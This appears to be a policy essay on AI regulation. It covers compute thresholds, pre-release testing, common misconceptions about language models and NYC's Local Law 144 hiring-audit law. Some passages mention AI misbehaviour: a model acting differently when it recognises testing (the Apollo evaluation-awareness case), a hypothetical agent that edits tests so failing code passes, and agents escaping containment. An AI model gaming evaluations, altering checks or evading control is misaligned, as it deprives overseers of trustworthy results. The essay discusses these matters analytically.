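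California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made part of this argument when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The decisions are compatible, since SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties, but they show that a policymaker can accept a measure while knowing its limits.

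*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that the threshold should identify models that deserve closer examination, and that other evidence should determine what precautions a company must take. The AI Act partly follows this approach. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

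This is a good answer to the complaint that compute doesn't measure danger. It is weaker against the complaint that dangerous models will slip through, because a filter is useful only if most of what it lets through is harmless. Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Officials can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but they will also catch more models that pose little risk.

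### What thirty days of testing can establish

Officials who replace compute with test scores still have to decide what the scores mean. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), proposes three steps. The official first decides whether a claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence, then states the claim exactly, and finally checks whether the evidence supports it.

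GPQA is a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle other sciences or open-ended questions. It does little to support the claim that the model can reason at graduate level in general. Supporting that claim would require tests of other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles.

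A claim can be true even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate. Salaudeen and colleagues also warned against inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from success at olympiad problems. A year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Helping to solve such problems is much better evidence of expert ability than an exam result. An official who took the warning as a reason to expect little from AI in mathematics would have been badly wrong.

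In the United States, officials may have to make such judgments within weeks. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in June the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. By early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its tests supported its conclusions.

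Thirty days of testing may be enough to discover that a model can do something dangerous, because one clear success proves it. Showing that the model can't do it is much harder, since a tester might find a better harness after the 30 days end.

Time also limits what testers can learn about rare failures. Three million tests in thirty days is 100,000 a day, or slightly more than one a second. Testers can manage that with short questions that software can mark. If each test were a two-hour task for an agent, they would need more than 8,000 copies of the model running day and night, and a way to mark the results.

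Short tests are least informative about how a model will behave when it thinks nobody is checking. Anthropic gave Apollo Research one early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, according to the company's own report, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* says that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment (here, whether it behaves as its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator declining to issue an assessment, in what appears to be the same case. The evaluator's decision was more useful to an official than a pass would have been, but a rule that recognised only "pass" and "fail" would have had no way to record it.

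The version that testers see may also differ from the one the public gets. The company can continue training the model before release, and can add tools or change its standing instructions afterwards. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend requiring developers to state, before a system is used in a critical field such as healthcare, which claims its tests support and why the tests are valid evidence for those claims. If the statement also specified the version and setup tested, officials would know which changes call for a new test.

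Some evidence about a model can come only from its use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions, which should make tests harder to recognise. Monitoring after release works best when the company runs the model on its own computers and can change or withdraw it. If the company has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep running the old version, so regulators have more reason to insist on thorough testing before publication.

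## Treating a chatbot as a person, as autocomplete or as a neutral core with a filter

Officials decide what to test a chatbot for based partly on what they think it is. An official who sees it as a kind of person may ask whether it is honest, while one who sees it as autocomplete may see no need to test it for dangerous abilities. An official who pictures a neutral machine with a filter on top may ask only what the filter blocks.

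### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin sorts common mistakes about language models into six types. Each starts from something true but conflates things that a policymaker needs to distinguish.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses | Policy error that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | The training objective and the deployed system | Officials overlook what a model can do with tools |
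| Models give the average of the internet | They learn how text usually continues | Everything a model could write and what it writes under particular settings | Officials treat bland or outdated answers as unavoidable |
| Models just memorise their data | They can recite some passages | Weights, conversation and outside storage | Rules target copied text and miss uncredited paraphrase |
| Models remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during use, but the product may keep records | The same three places | Rules cover "AI" in general and not the records |
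| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some filters really are separate | Weights and outside filters | Officials overlook the values that training puts into the weights |
| Models think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence and agency | Officials blame the system, or dismiss its risks |

This is a conceptual analysis, and Lin collected no data, so it can't show how many policymakers hold any of these beliefs. But Lin applies the scheme to the AI policies of the publisher SAGE and two psychology organisations, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), as they stood in April 2026, and finds wording that fits every misconception except the one about filters.

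Some of Lin's criticisms are useful. SAGE and the APS both warn that a model trained on data up to a certain year may give an incomplete picture. Lin replies that this depends on whether the system can search for newer material and how people check the result. Both also warn that a model may reproduce long passages from other sources, but Lin thinks unattributed borrowing of ideas is more common.

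Others seem less fair. The APS warned that models "can generate" text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", which is true and doesn't rule out that tools could help. The APA tells authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that products store data differently, but a researcher pasting a confidential manuscript into an unfamiliar chatbot should probably assume the company can read it.

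Better wording might also have changed little. Lin cites an analysis by He and Bu, who found that about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose AI use. Few authors did, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

### The chatbot as a person

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the correct policy was on a page linked from the same answer. Moffatt booked flights, applied well within the 90 days and didn't get a refund.

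*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) became known for the idea that the airline's chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member, and not the airline, used those words to describe what its argument amounted to. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

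Air Canada's argument grouped the chatbot with its human staff. But companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers, so treating the chatbot as an employee should still have left Air Canada responsible. Treating a chatbot as a person removes that responsibility only if the chatbot is also seen as independent, someone the company neither employs nor controls.

The case also reveals little about language models. Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. An employee may have typed the false answer into a script. Rivers didn't need to know where the answer came from, because the ruling depended on whose website it was and whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

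Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that if a law refers to AI "making" a decision, readers can lose sight of the people who chose the data, set the threshold and decided to act on the output. Brookings would keep "decide" for people and institutions, and use verbs like "score", "rank" and "classify" for software. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law or guidance could specify which contractor uses which face-matching software, who trained it and what threshold it uses. If an agency then loosened the threshold and let more impostors through, it would be clear that someone had chosen to loosen it.

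There is less evidence that human-like wording changes what people want from policy. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Both kinds of description led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI and to show more moral concern for AI in general. Calling the AI autonomous also made AI seem more threatening, but it didn't change participants' policy preferences. Calling it sentient had an inconsistent effect on those preferences. The experiments didn't measure views on who should pay when a system makes a mistake, so Brookings could still be right about responsibility.

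A law can also use human verbs for an AI and still be clear about who is liable, for example "if the AI's decision breaks this law, the bank must compensate the applicant". Brookings acknowledges that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor. Naming who is responsible probably matters more than which verb the law uses for the AI.

There is a serious case for keeping some of the language that Brookings would remove. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can legitimately attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so reliably predicts what it will do. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by trying to follow its calculations. Or suppose a company tells an AI agent to make some software pass its tests. The agent tries to repair the code, fails, and edits the tests instead. A manager who thought of the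 agent as pursuing a goal could have predicted this, while one who thought of it as completing text probably wouldn't have.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have called certain events signs that it was time to panic. One was AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites in pursuit of "whatever strange goals they have". Aaronson thinks these signs have now appeared. A rule about such agents would be hard to write without a word like "goal".

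Saying that a chatbot "wants" something doesn't have to shift responsibility. A dog wants things, and its owner may still have to pay if it bites someone.

Lin would accept words like "intention" for carefully specified functional roles. An agent could count as having a goal if it keeps finding new routes to the same result when someone blocks the first one. Testers can check whether it does this and whether it pursues the same result in different settings. People who agree on the test results may still disagree about whether to call this "wanting", but that disagreement is largely about words. Whether the system feels anything is a separate factual question, and there is no agreed test for it.

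Lin is not entirely consistent, concluding that the scheme doesn't settle whether models have agency or genuinely understand, even though it includes the claim that they have no unified beliefs or intentions. An official can use the distinction between competence and agency without accepting that claim.

### The chatbot as autocomplete

Language models learn by predicting the next token and write one token at a time, but that doesn't limit them to easy tasks. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people were mocking leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In 2026, AI systems, some working with mathematicians, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics. An official can't judge what a model can do from the fact that it predicts the next token, because this is true of both the older models and the newer ones.

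Predicting text well can require much more than knowing which words tend to go together. Suppose a document contains a multiplication problem with two six-digit numbers, and the model has to predict the answer. There are about 810 billion such problems, too many for a model to have seen them all. A model that regularly gives high probability to the right digits must have some way of working them out.

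In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying case after case. Most of the others were general proofs.

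The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and djbinder calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with internal Claude models. He set the direction, and Claude supplied some of the decisive steps. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument.

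The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers compiled the code dozens of times and used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembled it. They then ran the proof through several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

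No proof of the hypothesis existed before, so the models can't have copied one from their training data. This counts against Leach's claim that "rather than learning or understanding, AI models copy", which appears in a piece criticising senators' understanding of AI. Leach also writes that models "only predict", but predicting is different from copying, since a weather forecaster can predict tomorrow's weather without having a copy of it. Brookings warns against human-like language, but it likewise describes models as producing "the next most likely output" and denies that they have any understanding.

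The idea of autocomplete is useful for explaining why a model can write something plausible and false. Leach objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes such errors sound like rare flukes. "Stochastic parrots", a popular phrase for the same view, comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Lin points out that the claim about stitching words together without meaning was only one part of the paper. It also criticised the size of models, the origin of their data and the harm their text could do, and none of those criticisms depends on models being bad at mathematics.

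Mathematics also suits AI because software can check the answers. Even so, OpenAI had to withdraw three of its October proofs and repair fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues describe as normal for work at this level. Lin notes that using an automatic evaluator to search for new results works best when there are explicit criteria to check them against. When a chatbot writes to a benefits claimant, there is usually no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to catch a wrong date.

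In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted court decisions that a chatbot had invented. Judges elsewhere responded by ordering lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin objects that some of these orders cover "AI use" in general, so a lawyer who used AI only to correct commas might have to report it. An order requiring lawyers to confirm that every case they cite exists would address the actual problem, and it would also cover cases made up by a person.

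In medicine, the autocomplete view can lead people to underestimate the model and overestimate what it adds to an expert. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Lin cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Everett and colleagues later used the same written cases but had the clinician and the AI assess each one separately before the AI combined the two assessments. Clinicians then scored between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. A hospital regulator who had tested only the model, or only the arrangement in the first study, would have misjudged how well the arrangement in the second could work.

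Much of the argument over whether models "understand" is about what the word means. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the kind of understanding that comes with human experience. If one official thinks a model understands contracts and another thinks it only manipulates symbols, but both expect it to find the same errors in the same contracts, they have no factual disagreement that matters to a rule about contract software. If only the second official expects the model to fail on unusual clauses, they do disagree about a fact, and they can settle it by testing the model on some.

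SAGE and the APS could have drawn this distinction in their policies, which state that AI can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking". If this means that AI doesn't think the way people do, it may well be true, but it doesn't help authors decide what to use AI for. If it means that AI can't produce original work or find flaws in an argument, mathematical work from 2026 contradicts it.

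Aaronson complains about people who dismiss each new AI achievement as something nobody doubted, then name another that would change their minds. Lawmakers have a particular reason to avoid this habit, because a law they write now may still apply several model generations later.

### Post-training as a filter on a neutral core

Companies change a model's weights during post-training. They also use separate filters to block some requests and answers, and they can switch these off without changing the model. Many people imagine that the model behind the filter is neutral and that removing the filter would reveal its uncensored views, but removing it would leave the post-trained model.

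A copy of the model saved before post-training would not be neutral either. It continues text in ways that are likely given its training data. Given the question "Should buses be free?", it might add more exam questions or write an angry letter to a newspaper. The mix of opinions in these continuations depends on who wrote the training texts and which texts the developer collected.

Suppose 60% of voters, 85% of transport economists and 75% of the comments in the training data are against free buses. A model that reflects its data will oppose them about three times in four. A model could instead reflect the voters or the economists, give both sides equal space, or decline to take a side, and someone could call any of these neutral. Testers can measure how often a model takes each side, but not which balance is right. A developer who leaves the model as it was after pretraining has still chosen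 one of these options.

Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen protests. People can avoid these filters by running the model on their own computers. But some of the censorship is in the weights, because DeepSeek trained the model under state-mandated constraints. An official who tested only the app couldn't tell how much of the censorship came from the filters and how much from the weights.

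The example also partly supports the filter view. Independent groups removed much of the censorship without retraining the model from scratch. Some trained it further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, while others edited or removed the parameters most closely tied to censorship. The resulting models kept most of their abilities. A regulator deciding whether a company should publish a model's weights would do better to assume that other people can remove this kind of training than that it is permanent.

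But removing the censorship did not uncover a neutral model. Some of the groups taught it new answers, which they had to choose. It's easy to say what a factual answer about the killings in 1989 should include, but harder to say what a neutral answer on Taiwan's political status would be, because governments disagree about it.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows US agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second requires that models be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

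Parts of the order fit the idea of a neutral core. It describes biases as "built into" models and distorting their output, which suggests that the output would be undistorted without them. But the order attributes its main example to training, not a filter. It says a model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures because "it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The wording may also reflect politics more than any theory of how models work.

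The word "intentionally" causes a problem whatever the drafters believed. Suppose pretraining leaves a model favouring one party in 65% of its answers on disputed questions. If the developer does nothing, it hasn't intentionally encoded a partisan judgment, though the model may still fail the neutrality requirement. Training the model towards 50% involves a deliberate judgment about political balance, which someone who thinks 65% reflects the facts could call ideological.

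The order is easier to defend if read mainly as a rule against hidden judgments, which doesn't require a model to have a neutral core. Companies can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. But disclosing the system prompt alone would reveal little, because a political slant in the weights doesn't appear there.

In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which gives a better account of where a slant can come from. Agencies may ask vendors about pretraining, post-training, system prompts, filters, and changes made by resellers. OMB lists prompts and filters under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although neither involves training. The mistake does little harm, because agencies can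 ask about all of these sources.

However, these questions are optional. The minimum is an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. The summary often includes some test results, but an agency could meet the minimum without seeing the system prompt or any test for political bias.

One optional item is a test with paired prompts. A tester might ask for short profiles of a Democratic and a Republican senator, then compare them. This can detect a slant whether it comes from the weights, the system prompt or a filter, but the tester still has to decide which differences are unfair. If a court has convicted one of the senators of fraud, two equally flattering profiles would satisfy one idea of neutrality but violate the order's other principle, truth-seeking.

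Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that the order could put AI companies' federal contracts at risk. An agency that ends a contract for non-compliance can also charge the vendor for removing the model. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. A vendor that wants to keep its contract may train its model to avoid whatever an agency considers ideological, so the order could increase deliberate shaping of political answers.

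## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and what caused its failure

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of whether misunderstanding causes bad oversight. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The US order on neutral models is too recent to show its effect on oversight in practice, but the city has enforced Local Law 144 since 2023, and state auditors have called the enforcement ineffective. Companies, campaigners and researchers also left an unusually full record of what they told the city while it was writing the law and its rules.

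### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. An employer may use such a tool for a New York job only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten working days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

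The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote the rules for applying it. Under these rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview can therefore say it needs no audit.

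The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often.

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.98. Auditors also calculate ratios by race or ethnicity and for combinations such as Asian women. They may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

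American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP's FAQ for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require a company to act on a poor result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, all ten could be men.

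### How pooling can mislead

An audit can combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and DCWP told employers the data didn't have to come from the same type of position. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The invented numbers below show what can go wrong.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
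|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job Y | 40 of 400 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 500 (18%) | 147 of 500 (29.4%) | 1.63 |

In each job, the tool selects women at 70% of the rate for men. In the pooled data, women have the higher selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1 and the ratio for men is 0.61. Someone reading the audit would conclude that the tool disadvantages men. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the women applied for job X, where both men and women are more likely to be selected.

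Pooling jobs can also create a gap between men and women even if the tool treats them alike in each job. If most of the men apply for the job that is easier to get and most of the women for the other, the pooled rates will differ by sex, just as the overall rates differed in the earlier example for the two groups living mostly in different districts.

It is hard to tell how often either problem has occurred. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 62% of them, they couldn't identify the job for which employers had used the tool. They often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Some reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by four different employers, seemed to contain results from the same analyses.

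When there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so the results did not measure how the tool treats real people.

Another problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants, which the city doesn't let auditors guess. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also assesses 100 people who didn't state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.45. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that under extreme assumptions like this, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones.

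### Why so few audits appeared

Most employers seem to have published no audit. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

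The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer for which the students found no report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may not have heard of the law, or may still be waiting for an auditor. It may also have put the report where the students couldn't find it, sent its notices by email, or chosen not to publish an audit it has. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

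The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may have been right, because an employer needs an audit only if it gives the software's score enough weight in hiring. But nobody outside the company can check how much weight that is.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason to hide it. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 would give applicants evidence for such a lawsuit. In a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit.

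Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In the later, larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The gap between these findings is smaller than it appears, because the first counts individual ratios and the second counts audits, each of which contains many ratios. The nine low ratios in the earlier study could have come from as many as nine of its 13 reports.

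The law has had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. This doesn't show whether its hiring became fairer, since the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the people who replaced the tools.

### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement. DCWP had looked at 32 companies with published bias audits and, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential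 violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who performed them, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

DCWP has not fully investigated the 17 possible violations. All 32 companies had published at least something, so the comparison doesn't show how many other companies should have published an audit but didn't.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but the complaints often didn't reach it. When state auditors made test calls to the city's information line, staff misdirected 75% of them, and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

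The city's Office of Technology and Innovation had the technical expertise to help DCWP check the audits, but DCWP largely didn't ask. It didn't use its own enforcement workbook either. By Keil's standard, the failure to ask for help may matter more than any gaps in the officials' own knowledge.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had made it rely mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints but receives few will have little evidence either way. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it had this power.

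DCWP fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to consult the technology office and check audits more thoroughly. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Since then, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has required a study of how such tools affect employees.

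### How much lobbying explains

Companies tried to weaken the law from the start. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2020) opposed the bill that November, arguing that hiring algorithms "often help reduce bias". Groves and colleagues' study of the rule-making, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools the law covers.

The drafts partly support this. DCWP's first draft, from September 2022, covered tools that employers used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the next version dropped "or modify". DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) shows that the US Chamber of Commerce then wanted the law to cover only tools that made the decision alone, and that ADP, a payroll and personnel company, had praised the first draft for leaving out "supplemental" uses of machine learning.

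But the three-part definition was already in the first draft, so companies' comments on that draft can't explain most of the narrowing, though the companies may have lobbied earlier. DCWP also refused some of their requests. ADP and the Chamber wanted to let employers use their own staff as auditors, but the final rule forbids it. The final rule also broadened the definition of machine learning.

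DCWP kept its definition even though it knew that the wording might let employers avoid the law. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every tool as one part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor counted most. BABL AI, an auditing company that would have gained from a broader law, said that employers very rarely used tools in the ways the definition described.

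### A test for blaming misunderstanding

A critic can find a mistaken assumption behind almost any rule that fails. To blame the failure on the assumption, the critic should be able to show four things:

1. The text of the rule presupposes a false claim about the technology.
2. There is evidence that lawmakers relied on that claim.
3. A better rule was available.
4. The rule failed because the claim was false.

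Pooling is the most promising candidate. Mixing data from different jobs makes most sense if a tool's impact ratio stays the same wherever employers use it. But it also makes sense as a way to save money and collect enough data, since a firm with 30 applicants a year can't calculate reliable ratios for a dozen groups.

The published record shows no sign that officials relied on the false claim, and there is good evidence that people had explained the problem to them. In November 2020, BetaNYC (2020) and ten other campaign groups told the bill's sponsor that existing law requires employers to measure unequal effects among the applicants for a particular job. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020) said that a tool might perform differently on a population unlike the one its developers used to build and test it. *Testimony of Manish Raghavan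 before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020) warned that an audit "cannot certify that a tool is free of bias".

Council members may not have read or believed these warnings. But according to ADP, which objected to the cost and duplication, several people later asked DCWP to require a separate audit by each employer. DCWP's requirement that employers contribute their own data to a pooled audit also suggests that the agency saw part of the problem.

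DCWP could have written a better rule by requiring a ratio for each job, or at least each employer, wherever there was enough data. In the example above, this would have revealed a ratio of 0.70 in both jobs. But it would not have fixed the law's main failure, which was that most employers published no audit. Misleading audits are a separate failure, which stronger enforcement alone would not have prevented.

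The definition of a covered tool does better on some parts of the test. It presupposes that a score with no more weight than the other criteria can't dominate a decision. This is false. If an employer adds up three marks out of ten, one of them from the tool, the tool's mark can still determine the ranking when the other two vary little between candidates.

| Candidate | Software score | Experience | Interview | Total |
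|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 7 | 16 |

The three criteria have equal weight, but the software's score determines the order because the other two scores hardly vary. Candidate C scores higher than A on experience and the interview but still comes last. The rule doesn't clearly require an audit of this software.

Wright and colleagues suggest a better definition that would cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. The narrow definition probably also contributed to the law's failure, given how many employers said the law didn't apply to them. There is no evidence that officials believed equal weight meant equal influence. DCWP said only that it wanted to give the definition "greater focus", and it had received warnings about evasion. It seems to have deliberately limited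 the law's reach, though it may not have realised by how much.

Another part of the definition covers only methods in which a computer at least partly determines which inputs matter and how much. A formula a recruiter wrote to deduct points for a year out of work would not be covered, even though such a gap can be a proxy for having had children. BABL AI had also warned DCWP about such simple formulas.

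Misunderstanding could also help explain why DCWP's reviewers missed most of the possible violations. Reviewers need some technical knowledge to check an auditor's methods, but not to check whether a company has posted its results. They had also not used the workbook or asked the technology office, so poor procedure is at least as good an explanation.

Employers' discretion and weak enforcement explain more of the failure than misunderstanding does. However, the test is strict and will miss some real cases, because officials rarely write down an assumption they haven't noticed they are making. The Council also passed the bill under a "message of necessity", which allows a vote without the usual waiting period, so some members may not have studied the final text closely enough to have any theory about it.

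### The case that officials need not understand the technology

Some would say that officials don't need to understand machine learning to regulate it. A legislature can ban toasters that give people electric shocks without knowing how to wire one. It could also make employers pay when their hiring software discriminates. The companies that know the software best would then have a reason to look for discrimination, and the law could stay the same when the technology changed.

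On this view, insisting that officials first understand the technology gives influence to the companies that can explain it. ADP argued that an employer's own staff would often be the best auditors because of "their expertise in the systems". Industry witnesses before the US Senate had a similar opportunity to shape how senators saw AI.

Illinois has moved towards a rule based on outcomes. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to its human rights law, in force since January 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to tell people about it. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 can satisfy New York City's Local Law 144 by publishing the figure, but in Illinois it might have to defend its decisions. It is too early to say whether the amendments reduce discrimination.

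BetaNYC and the other groups wanted something similar in New York. They asked the Council to penalise the sale or use of biased tools and to let applicants sue. They feared that the law would be "little more than a dead letter" without that right. Labour and civil society groups later went further and used the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* to ask for a moratorium instead of audits. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio.

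A moratorium would need the least technical knowledge, but it could remove tools that are fairer than the recruiters who would replace them. It would also be hard on large employers. In DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the hospital group NYU Langone reports receiving 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year.

Liability works only if people can find out that a tool harmed them. Rejected applicants rarely know how a tool scored them or how it treated others, so they would still need some of the disclosure that Local Law 144 was meant to provide. Contracts can also shift the cost of liability from employers to vendors. AI Now (2020) told the Council that several prominent vendors offered to cover their customers' legal fees or liabilities. That could encourage vendors to fix their tools, but it could also make employers less careful about which ones they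 buy.

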